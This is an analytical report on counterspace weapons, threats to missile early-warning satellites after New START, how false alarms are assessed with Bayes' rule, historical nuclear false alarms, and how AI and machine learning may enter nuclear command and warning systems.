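A counterspace weapon is anything used to disrupt, blind, damage or destroy satellites or their links. Most do not need to touch the satellite.

| Method | What it does | Can the effect be undone? | Can the victim tell who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns a radio link in noise | Yes, when the transmitter stops | Often, by locating the transmitter |
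| Dazzling | Floods an optical sensor with laser light | Usually, though a stronger beam can burn the sensor | Sometimes, from the direction of the beam |
| Cyber intrusion | Corrupts data or disrupts control from the ground | Sometimes | Slowly and uncertainly |
| Close approach | Brings another spacecraft within reach | Yes, if it only watches | Yes, but the purpose may stay unknown |
| Destruction | Breaks up or disables the satellite | No | Easily for a missile from the ground, less so for a device already in orbit |

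Responsibility for jamming can remain disputed even after the jammer is located. After GPS signals failed across parts of Norway and Finland during a NATO exercise in November 2018, the Norwegian government said it had proof that Russia was responsible, but Russia denied it.

Cyber operations can hide their origin, and they can also miss their target. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia–Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025. In one case, a pro-Russian group called for an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish company that sells radar images to Ukraine, but published the address of a European Space Agency website instead.

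Physically destroying a satellite is the easiest form of interference to recognise, but the debris makes its effects the hardest to confine. Samson and Brett report that anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have left 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 (about 40 per cent) are still in orbit.

Governments may also choose not to disclose interference. Gleason and Riesbeck found in 2020 that Washington did not publicly name those who interfered with its satellites, partly because doing so could reveal what the satellites could sense. Public records therefore probably understate how much interference there is.

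### Weapons and incidents in 2026

Thirteen countries have or are developing counterspace weapons, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), which is based on public information up to 28 February. Armed forces have used only non-destructive ones in actual conflicts. The foundation judges that the United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026).

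In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own dead satellites with a ground-launched missile. China did the same in 2007, and the U.S. Space Force believes China now has an operational missile that can reach satellites in low orbits. In 2013 China also launched an object that climbed to 30,000 kilometres, not far below the main American warning satellites. These are the Space Force's claims about its rivals, and its fact sheet does not describe American weapons. The United States made the first destructive test in 1959. American inspection satellites have recently flown close to three Chinese satellites. In autumn 2026 the air force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed that the United States has weapons in orbit.

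New START's expiry does not mark an obvious turning point in this build-up. At a May panel transcribed in *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, the analyst Clayton Swope said he could find nothing in the past year that differed greatly from earlier years. He compared the trend to water slowly heating around a frog.

The suspected Russian nuclear weapon would be a much larger change. CSIS's *A New Era* cites a 2025 American intelligence report that Russia is working on a satellite to carry a nuclear warhead for use against other satellites. An explosion in low orbit would destroy nearby satellites at once, and lingering radiation would wear out others over the following weeks and months. It would damage Russia's own satellites too. Stein thinks Russian planners want such a weapon because constellations of hundreds or thousands of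 small satellites are too numerous to shoot down one by one.

Russia has already put a satellite into an unusual, high-radiation orbit, perhaps to see how electronics survive there. Stein says the satellite seems to have failed. There is no public evidence that it carried a nuclear weapon, and CSIS's *Space Threat Assessment 2025* (2025) found no public information on how close Russia was to launching one. Placing a nuclear weapon in orbit would violate Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which does not depend on New START.

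The best-documented incident since February involves ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite operated by ICEYE's American arm. Russia launched six military satellites in April, and in May most of them turned their orbits by about 0.8 degrees to match that of ICEYE-X36. Tom's Hardware's *Russian military satellite closes from 200 miles to 3 miles* reports that one passed within 2.5 kilometres of it on 26 May. Two satellites in the same orbital plane can stay close using little fuel, whereas satellites whose orbits cross at an angle pass each other at high speed. Turning an orbit takes a lot of fuel. At 7,600 metres a second, a direct turn of 0.8 degrees requires a change in velocity of 2 × 7,600 × sin 0.4°, or about 106 metres a second, while climbing ten kilometres from the same orbit requires about five. The Russian operators are therefore unlikely to have made the turn by accident.

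ICEYE moved its satellite, which led to more Russian manoeuvres, according to UNN's *Activity of Russian satellites raises concerns for Starlink*, a Ukrainian report of a Reuters interview. On 15 and 16 October one of the Russian satellites, Cosmos 2612, moved from more than 200 miles away to about three miles away. Defense News' *‘The West can’t stop me’* (2026) gives its closest distance as a third of a mile, while Business Standard's *US accuses Russia of exhibiting 'threatening satellite behavior' in space* (2026) relays a claim of 100 feet. Cosmos 2612 began to pull back on 18 October. Three days later the United States accused Russia at the United Nations of behaviour "consistent with on-orbit weapons operations".

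No one has reported damage. LeoLabs, an American tracking company, said the manoeuvres did not establish hostile intent. Swope thought Russia probably meant to direct some kind of energy at the satellite, but this was a guess based on how close Cosmos 2612 came. Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker, warned that if ICEYE-X36 did fail, it would be hard to prove that Cosmos 2612 was the cause.

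The end of New START does not explain this encounter. The treaty probably did not protect commercial satellites, and it set no minimum distance between spacecraft. The U.S. Space Force also lists four probable Russian anti-satellite prototypes, launched between 2019 and 2025 while the rule was in force, in orbits that matched those of American national security satellites.

Britain's space command says that Russia persistently jams British military satellites. No publicly known case since February involves an American or Russian missile-warning satellite, although governments have reasons to keep such a case secret.

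### How a conventional war can reach warning satellites

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share assets or vulnerabilities, so that an attack on one threatens the other. In 2018 Acton argued that American early-warning satellites are a dangerous case. Their infrared sensors would detect a nuclear attack, but they also detect conventional ballistic missiles and alert the defences that try to shoot them down.

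If China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan, China might blind the American satellites that detect missile launches so that more of its conventional missiles would get through to an American air base. The attack could have a military purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons. But the United States has few warning satellites, and losing even some could leave it less able to detect a nuclear launch. American leaders would know the satellites had been lost but would have to guess why China attacked them.

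Acton described three ways this could lead to nuclear escalation. The Americans might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. They might think they were about to lose the ability to limit the damage from a nuclear war, by intercepting missiles or destroying them before launch, and feel pressure to act while they still could. Or they might fear for the survival of their nuclear forces. In Schelling's model, the first raises P, the estimated probability that the other side will strike, even though the other side's nuclear intentions have not changed.

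Chinese military writing gives some support to the premise. It lists early-warning satellites among possible targets of attacks to "blind and deafen the enemy", according to a US Defense Intelligence Agency finding quoted by Breaking Defense. The US Space Force also suspects China of developing jammers against protected military communications satellites, which present the same problem because they carry both nuclear orders and everyday military traffic.

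Some nuclear experts reply that Russia would never attack American warning satellites, because Moscow knows that doing so might provoke a nuclear response. Washington has encouraged that belief through its 2018 nuclear policy review, which listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. The war in Ukraine partly fits this view. American satellites have helped to warn Ukraine of Russian missile attacks, and there is no public sign that Russia has interfered with them. But the United States is not fighting in that war, so Russia would risk far more by blinding the satellites than by tolerating them. Acton's argument concerns a war in which Russia has already taken that risk.

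Fear of a nuclear response should also deter an attacker more from destroying a warning satellite than from disrupting it for an hour. In a 2017 study cited by Breaking Defense, James Miller and Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security saw growing incentives to use cyber weapons early in a conflict, and perhaps counterspace weapons later, because both sides were likely to think non-lethal attacks less risky. The purpose of these attacks, which commanders find easiest to justify, is also the hardest to determine.

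### Four possible futures for the rule

Gleason and Riesbeck tried in 2020 to work out what would follow if New START ended, and described four possible futures.

In the first, Washington and Moscow continue to leave each other's satellites alone without any agreement. In the second, they sign a new bilateral ban. In the third, other countries join such a ban, or the UN Security Council imposes one. In the last, Washington and Moscow begin to interfere routinely with each other's monitoring satellites, even in peacetime, and other states follow their example.

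Demand for satellite monitoring rises in all four cases because the inspections are gone, but the cases differ in how stable space would be. The two men expected a bilateral agreement to keep stability at roughly its existing level and a wider agreement to improve it. Restraint without an agreement would look much the same from day to day but would be weaker in a crisis. Military lawyers could no longer delay an order to interfere with a satellite on the grounds that it broke a treaty, and no treaty body would keep the two sides talking.

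The situation in 2026 is closest to the first future. There is no new agreement, and a multilateral one looks unlikely, given that in April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that merely reaffirmed the existing ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. There is also no public evidence of the routine interference described in the last future, at least against the two countries' own monitoring satellites.

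The match is imperfect because Gleason and Riesbeck imagined that each government would decide to keep the old practice, and neither government has publicly announced such a decision since February. Putin's offer of September 2025 covered the treaty's central limits but not satellites. The restraint is inferred from the lack of reported incidents. Commercial satellites, which the paper treated mainly as a supplement to government ones, are already in a situation closer to the last future it describes.

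Gleason and Riesbeck's assumption that other countries would follow the example of Washington and Moscow also looks doubtful. Most of the 13 countries in the Secure World Foundation's assessment began work on counterspace weapons while the two largest space powers were still bound by the ban. The ban covered conduct, not weapons development, so this does not refute the assumption, but it suggests that other governments were paying more attention to the military value of satellites than to New START.

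### Law or self-interest

The end of the ban matters little if fear of retaliation protected the satellites all along. The best evidence for this view is China, which never accepted that the ban applied to it. Yet Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that China, like Russia, which was bound by the ban, had so far avoided jamming missile-warning satellites and others directly linked to nuclear operations. The absence of any known change since February also supports this view.

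The objection is probably right about peacetime attacks on warning satellites, which would gain little and risk a great deal with or without a treaty. But China has not fought a major war since satellites became important to its opponents, so its record shows only how it behaves when it has little reason to attack them. Its military writings are less reassuring about what it might do in a war. A treaty might not have helped much in that case either. New START allowed a party to withdraw at three months' notice if its supreme interests were at stake, and a government already fighting the United States might not have waited that long.

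The rule mattered more when self-interest gave a less clear answer. Suppose that Russia dazzles an American reconnaissance satellite for ten minutes during a crisis, while mobile missiles leave their base. The satellite is unharmed, and few people would expect a nuclear response. New START would have prohibited this if the satellite was monitoring compliance with the treaty, and Russian commanders would have had to weigh that before giving the order. Now the United States can appeal only to vaguer principles. Swope made a similar complaint about the approach to ICEYE-X36, which he thought was plainly hostile, but "there's no norm that you could point to".

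Those ten minutes would also harm the United States more than they would have in 2019, when Russian notifications and American inspections could help fill a gap in the satellite record. Now the United States can fill that gap only with other intelligence or guesses.

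## How early warning is read, and misread

Warning officers may have only a few minutes to decide whether a signal means that missiles are on their way, whereas a gap in the reconnaissance record can last for days without forcing anyone to act. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes the American requirement for warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring". These demands conflict, because an officer who waits for a second sensor gets a less ambiguous answer but leaves the president less time to act on it.

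### Heat and radar echoes

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for about three to five minutes and leave a plume of very hot gas. Infrared sensors on satellites detect this heat against the background of the Earth. The main American warning satellites are in geosynchronous orbit. They circle at the rate the Earth turns, so each keeps the same region in view (GAO, *Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). A handful can cover most of the planet. Others on long elliptical orbits linger over the Arctic, which geosynchronous satellites cover poorly.

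Satellites can show where a missile came from and roughly where it is going. They are less useful for following it to its target, because the warheads give off much less heat once the engines stop and the warheads coast through space. Sunlight can also cause false alarms. In *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites, Hendrickx attributes at least one Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, to the setting sun.

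A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. A series of echoes shows an object's path and where it will land, even if the object is cold. But the Earth's curve hides even a warhead 1,000 kilometres up until it is about 3,400 kilometres from the radar, measured along the ground. At six kilometres a second, the warhead covers that distance in a little over nine minutes. The United States gains time by placing some of its radars far forward, in Alaska, Greenland and Britain.

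Radars also give false alarms. In October 1960 the new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and its computers treated them as missiles. An infrared satellite would not have given this false alarm, because the Moon has no rocket plume. Two satellites of the same design might both react to the same sunlit cloud, but the cloud would not produce a radar echo that moves like a warhead. Operators therefore want two sensors that work on different physical principles.

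Two different sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States retaliates, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026). The American armed forces call this requirement "dual phenomenology". It is harder to apply to bombers and cruise missiles, which give off little heat and do not follow a predictable arc.

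### The American system

The United States has relied on infrared satellites since 1970. GAO counts ten elements in the current system, the Space Based Infrared System, including some sensors mounted on other satellites. GAO warns that the system's few satellites in geosynchronous orbit are valuable targets with predictable positions.

Their replacements are late. The Space Force had planned to launch the first at the end of 2025, but Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported a delay until at least March 2026. On 12 February 2026, the Vulcan rocket, which was due to carry the satellite, had a booster fault on another mission. The Space Force then grounded Vulcan, and Breaking Defense's *Vulcan grounding could impact multiple Space Force, NRO satellite launches* (2026) listed the warning satellite's launch among those most likely to be delayed.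 OutRocket's *USSF-57*, an unofficial tracker page, now lists the launch for 2027.

The plan for the Arctic is also in dispute. The Space Force's 2027 budget request contains no money for two new polar warning satellites, on the grounds that networks in lower orbits will cover the region. A House committee has authorised $415 million to keep the programme going, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*.

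Those lower networks are not ready. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first launch to medium orbit has slipped from late 2026 to spring 2027 because a key component remains unproven. A satellite in low orbit can watch any one place for only about ten minutes per pass, so the Pentagon plans to have at least 300 to 500 there. It plans to replace each after about five years. The first working group will include 28 satellites for missile tracking and should begin to provide data in 2027 (Smith, 2026, *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites*). GAO found that the agency in charge had overestimated how ready some of its technology was and had no schedule for the whole network.

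The delays mean that the United States will depend for longer on a few satellites that are hard to replace, but none of this proves that it has a gap in its coverage today.

### Russian satellites and radars

Russia has fewer working early-warning satellites than it wants, but outsiders disagree about how many are working. *Early warning*, a page maintained by the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, counts six launches of new-generation satellites since November 2015 and lists four of the satellites as possibly working in January 2026. Four may be enough to watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

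In December 2025 Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, concluded from orbital data that only one of Russia's missile-warning satellites still worked, as NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reported. The others no longer seemed to be making the regular corrections that had kept older Russian satellites in position. Other satellite watchers disagreed, pointing out that four of the satellites had begun to drift west together in September, which looked like a planned move. One of these watchers had also picked up radio signals consistent with normal operation. Podvig then accepted that he might have written the satellites off too soon.

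Russia has coped with worse gaps in early warning before. In 2014 it could monitor American launches from space for only three hours a day, according to The Moscow Times, and for part of 2015 it had no working warning satellites at all. Its planners had long treated satellites as useful but not essential, and relied on radars, backup communications and sensors that would detect nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

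*Early warning* lists 15 operational radars at 11 sites, one of them in Belarus. On 23 May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked the site at Armavir, in southern Russia, and appear to have damaged both of its radars. The list still includes them, but there is no firm public evidence that they are working again. On 26 May there were reports of an attack on another radar, at Orsk, where the damage is also unclear.

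Russia did not respond to these attacks with nuclear weapons, which is somewhat reassuring. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to think the attacks were preparation for a nuclear strike. They might judge an American attack on the same radar very differently.

### China's move towards launch on warning

China has both early-warning satellites and radars. It put two more satellites, probably carrying infrared sensors, into geosynchronous orbit in 2024 and early 2025, according to a Heritage Foundation summary of the Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese forces. The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre can have the alert within three to four minutes. Several large radars can track missiles thousands of kilometres away.

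The Pentagon believes that China intends to use this system for an "early warning counterstrike", or launch on warning, and that it has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles for this purpose. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon expects China to keep refining this capability and training for it through the rest of the decade. This is a rival government's assessment, and independent researchers are still unsure what is in the silos. Still, a country that wanted the option of launching on warning would build such satellites, radars and silos.

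Richter and Tom doubt that China has paired this option with a firm two-sensor rule. A 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses fast reaction and hardly mentions false alarms. A recent article praised the head of a missile research office for removing security measures that slowed command. Chinese engineers have also studied combining data from several sensors into one assessment. That can reduce random errors and keep the system working if a sensor fails, but it can also leave officers unable to tell whether two sensors agreed or one outweighed the other.

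The evidence is indirect because China's real procedures are secret. Some Chinese experts take the danger of false alarms seriously. A 2021 article in the armed forces' newspaper cited past cases as a reason not to automate retaliation.

### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference a second sensor makes. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that in peacetime the chance that an attack is under way at a given moment is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in every 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. If p is the initial probability, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

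p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million moments contain an attack, and an early-warning sensor detects 990 of them. In the other 99,999,000 moments, it gives 99,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 100,989 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent.

A second sensor whose errors are independent of the first's would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 100 of the false alarms. If both sensors give an alarm, the chance of a real attack is 980 in 1,080, or about 91 per cent.

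In a crisis, the chance of an attack before any alarm might be 1 in 1,000. The same calculation then gives much higher figures.

| Evidence | Starting chance 1 in 100,000 | Starting chance 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, which gives an alarm | 1% | 50% |
| Two sensors, both giving an alarm | 91% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors, one giving an alarm and one clear | 0.01% | 1% |

A state that loses one of its two sensors can no longer use it to confirm or disprove an alarm from the other. In the crisis example, two working sensors soon give a leader a fairly clear answer, putting the probability of an attack at either 99.9 per cent or 1 per cent. With one sensor, the probability stays at 50 per cent, which is the threshold for striking in Schelling's first table.

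A crisis can change how likely an alarm is to be real, even if every sensor works as well as before. A signal that was almost certainly false in peacetime becomes as likely to be real as false. Leaders may make this worse if, as Schelling feared, they tell their officers to act on weaker evidence. Suppose the new instructions raise detection to 99.9 per cent but also raise the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100. A single alarm in the crisis is then only about 9 per cent likely to be real, but a frightened government receives ten times as many false alarms.

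Real officers see more than a yes-or-no warning, including how many missiles there seem to be and where they are heading. An attack with five missiles makes little military sense against a country that could reply with hundreds. Nobody can measure the starting chance. The 91 per cent also depends on the two sensors' errors being unrelated, and anything that misleads both at once would lower it.

### Three false alarms

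On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from a simulated attack into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected a missile, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes, roughly a fifth of the time that land-based missiles would have taken to arrive.

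On 3 June 1980, warning screens first showed missiles launched from submarines, which would have left only ten to fifteen minutes to respond. The count went from two missiles to more than 200, then to none. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had detected no missiles, and a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar had caused the alarm. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. The fault recurred three days later.

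In both cases the errors arose in the computers and communication lines that carried the sensors' data, not in the sensors themselves. Having two kinds of sensor still helped, because officers could check what each had detected. They could not easily have done this if the system had given them only a combined verdict, as some of the Chinese research proposes.

The third case involved a real rocket. At dawn on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and NASA scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off the Norwegian coast, to study the Northern Lights. A Russian radar 470 miles away detected it, according to Gizmodo's *One of Russia's Last Remaining Early-Warning Satellites Just Died*. To the radar crew, it resembled a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Such a missile might have reached Moscow in about ten minutes. Norway had told the Russian government about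 the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crew.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After several minutes of tracking, Russian officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists think later accounts have exaggerated how close Yeltsin came to a decision. The alarm still reached him because a message had gone astray in an office, a failure that better sensors would not have fixed.

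### Does the record show that the system is safe?

Optimists note that people caught every known false alarm before anyone fired. In 1980 the US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that the American system had produced 147 false alarms in eighteen months serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. After the 1979 alarm, the United States built a separate test centre to keep simulated attacks out of the live system.

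The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a near miss is evidence of danger as well as of safety. Organisations that catch an error tend to congratulate themselves and pay less attention to why it happened. One of his cases is from 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape of a missile attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a real missile was about to hit Florida. NORAD learned that the report was false only after the expected time of impact had passed without an explosion. Test data also caused the false alarm of November 1979.

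Sagan has the stronger argument, though his cases do not show how large the danger is. Governments have had large missile forces, and sensors to warn of them, for about sixty years. If the risk of a mistaken launch had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 0.95⁶⁰, or about 1 in 20. A risk that high is therefore unlikely, but the absence of a mistaken launch is easily consistent with a risk of 1 per cent a year, which few people would accept indefinitely.

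Most of the known alarms also happened when the two sides were not close to war. Relations were poor in 1979 and 1980, but there was no direct military confrontation, and in 1995 relations between Russia and the West were fairly good. Officers therefore had good reason to doubt what they saw. Far fewer of the known alarms came during a crisis, when an attack is already more likely and doubt is harder to justify.

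### When a satellite goes silent

In all these cases, officers could check the alarm by looking for the missiles. But if a warning satellite stops sending data, there may be no missile to look for. A clear radar screen does not rule out an attack, because an enemy might disable the satellite first and fire later.

American officers would have reason to worry about losing a satellite. Stein finds that Russian planners, like Soviet ones before them, regard destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. In CFR's view, the end of New START makes analysts more likely to suspect an attack if a warning satellite is blinded. *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that even an accidental satellite failure can seem to threaten a state's ability to detect a nuclear strike.

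If a satellite stopped transmitting, operators would first check their own equipment, since a broken antenna or a cut cable on the ground can look like a satellite failure. They could try another ground station within minutes. If they still received no signal, they would look for signs of whether the cause was a fault or interference.

| Evidence | Malfunction | Jamming or dazzling | Physical attack |
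|---|---|---|---|
| Last data from the satellite | Often a rising temperature, falling voltage or drifting aim | Usually normal until the interference begins | Usually normal, then a sudden stop |
| Radio link and sensor | Weak or missing signal without added noise | Strong noise on the link, or a sensor flooded with light while other systems work | No signal |
| View from telescopes, radars or nearby satellites | An intact satellite, perhaps tumbling | An intact satellite in its normal position | Debris, a changed orbit or another spacecraft close by |
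| Other satellites | Normal, unless a solar storm affects several | Possible trouble with links or sensors exposed to the same source | Possible failures close together in time |

None of these signs is conclusive. A battery can fail without warning, and a cyberattack can shut a satellite down in a way that looks like a software fault. Some checks are also slow, since a telescope may need darkness or clear skies and engineers can take days to reconstruct a failure. The United States keeps inspection satellites in geosynchronous orbit partly for this reason. *USSF-87*, an account of the February mission by the launch company ULA, says the mission is meant to help detect disturbances there, characterise them and attribute them to a source. But an inspection satellite has to be close enough to help, and it may need time to get there. Outsiders studied Russia's satellites for weeks in the winter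 of 2025–26 without settling whether one or four were working.

Even a correct diagnosis may not tell a leader what matters most, which is whether a nuclear attack has begun. Suppose, again for illustration, that on a given day in a crisis the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000, and that an attacker would begin by silencing this satellite half the time. Nuclear attacks would then cause 5 silences in every 10,000 such days. Malfunctions cause another 10, and an enemy who wants only to protect its conventional missiles from American defences causes 10 more. A silent satellite therefore means a nuclear attack in 5 cases out of 25, or 20 per cent.

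If engineers then find a failed battery and can rule out sabotage, the danger disappears. But if they rule out a malfunction, the chance of a nuclear attack rises to 5 in 15, or 33 per cent, so a sound investigation can make the leader more afraid. Further study of the satellite may not help, because the same jammer or missile could serve either purpose. Leaders would have to look for other evidence of intent, such as movements of the enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or ask the other government directly.

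When a warning satellite stops transmitting, it does not start a thirty-minute countdown as an alarm does. A leader can wait for more evidence as long as other sensors would still detect a launch. This is the best argument for the large American network in low orbit, where losing one satellite among hundreds would leave only a small gap. Until that network is ready, the United States has to rely on a few satellites whose coverage partly overlaps. If one failed where the overlap was thin, officers might be unable to tell whether a launch had begun until the warheads rose above a radar's horizon.

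## Where AI enters nuclear command, and what human control means

Existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). Older software of this kind follows rules that engineers wrote. The current debate is about machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples.

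Machine learning could affect a nuclear decision in five ways. It could launch weapons automatically, combine warning data, help intelligence analysts find the other side's forces, or draft options for a leader. It could also be part of conventional military tools whose output reaches the people who make nuclear decisions.

Accounts conflict on how far AI has entered nuclear command. Shanahan, a retired American general, wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or its formal decision procedures. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Kimball (2026), writing a year after Shanahan in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, described the American, Chinese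 and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command and control, but named no nuclear system that already uses it. They disagree partly about what counts as nuclear command.

### Automatic launch

Once switched on, an automatic launch system could fire nuclear weapons without any further human decision. The closest known example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and its communications link to the leadership was dead, authority to launch passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that, in most accounts, the system would also fire rockets that broadcast the launch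 order.

Specialists still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. Russian officers have said it is still in service, but there is no public evidence of its current design or of any use of machine learning.

In these accounts Perimeter was only partly automatic, because the officer still had to act. Unlike launch on warning, it also required signs of explosions before a launch. That could make it safer, since a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to fire on a doubtful alarm. But the communications check would be least useful in a large conventional war, when bombing or jamming might already have cut the link, leaving only the explosion sensors and one isolated officer to prevent a mistaken launch.

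The United States has had a system that transmits a launch order automatically, but only after a person activates it. The US government promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop", and the US Air Force chose to keep crews on the nuclear-capable B-21 bomber. Russia has shown more interest in removing crews. In 2018 President Putin described Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years. Horowitz notes that outsiders dispute how close it is to deployment.

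There is no public evidence that China has an automatic launch system. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a retired Chinese missile officer, Yang Chengjun, who said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy weapons landed. Such a response would require fast procedures, but people could still make the decision to launch.

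Russia may have more use for automation than the United States. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former American officials, makes the stronger claim that Russia needs an automated chain of command. A plausible reason is fear that a first strike would kill Russia's leaders before they could respond. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest coercion as another motive. A computer will carry out a threat even when the consequences would make a person back down, so a leader who hands it the decision may frighten an opponent more easily.

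### Combining warning data

Data fusion software can combine infrared images, radar tracks and launch notices into one estimate of what is happening. It might reveal a pattern too faint for any one sensor to detect.

Little is public about whether the United States uses machine learning to judge whether a nuclear attack has begun. Scharre and Depp mention its use in cybersecurity for nuclear communications, which protects the data but does not make that judgment. ChinaTalk's introduction says that AI is starting to "creep into" command and early warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* concludes from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that AI is entering systems meant to predict a nuclear launch before it happens, part of what the military calls "left of launch" operations. This is a journalist's conclusion, not an official one.

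China probably combines its warning data at joint theatre command posts, but Su and colleagues had seen nothing directly linking AI to this work. Whether Russia's warning centres use machine learning is unknown.

A combined estimate can overstate how far two sensors agree. Suppose, in the earlier crisis example, that a fusion program classifies a faint radar echo as a missile whenever the infrared signal is strong. The screen then shows two sources in agreement, and an officer may report near-certainty to the president. But the radar has added almost no evidence, so the probability that the missile is real is still close to the 50 per cent implied by a single alarm. Designers can reduce this problem by showing each sensor's own reading beside the combined estimate.

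### Finding missiles and submarines

The Pentagon has openly adopted AI for intelligence analysis. According to Scharre and Depp, it recently used AI to support analysis and planning for operations in Iran. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort, set out to build ocean data sets and train software to outperform people at tracking in anti-submarine warfare. Similar tools could be used to search for nuclear forces, though no government has publicly confirmed that it uses AI to track another country's nuclear launchers in real time. There is even less public evidence about Russian and Chinese tools for this purpose.

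The fear of being tracked is better documented. In 2018 two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for finding mobile missile launchers. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, raised the concern that AI and new sensors would expose American submarines. It proposed mobile land-based missiles as a backup, the kind of weapon that the Tsinghua researchers thought was becoming easier to find.

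### Planning options

Decision support is software that sorts data, assesses a situation or proposes options to a human who decides. In nuclear planning, it could match weapons to targets, estimate casualties and draft a list of possible responses.

The clearest official statement came in March 2025, when General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", with AI subordinate to human authority. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and communications and also integrating AI. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* lists these as separate items, so his remarks do not establish that AI is going into the nuclear command system.

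Neither Russia nor China has made a comparable public statement about using AI to draft nuclear options. Western studies cited by Su and colleagues find that Russian experts broadly want people to remain central to decisions on nuclear use, but these attitudes are not evidence of what Russian planners have installed.

Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive computer-generated lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. A program built from past strike plans might rank twelve ways to retaliate but omit making a telephone call or waiting an hour. The president would then choose freely from a list that lacked the best option. Human staffs also leave out options, but a president can ask a staff officer what else they considered and why they rejected it.

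### Conventional tools that reach nuclear leaders

Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter systems next to nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, and many conventional networks and sensors feed into them or could.

AI can influence a nuclear commander's judgment even if no one has put it into the nuclear command system. Suppose an image-recognition program marks twelve trucks near a Chinese base as missile launchers. An analyst uses a chatbot to condense thirty reports, and the summary omits a warning that the images were cloudy. The next morning, a nuclear commander is briefed that mobile missiles are dispersing and thinks China may be preparing to attack. The commander may not know that software identified the trucks as launchers.

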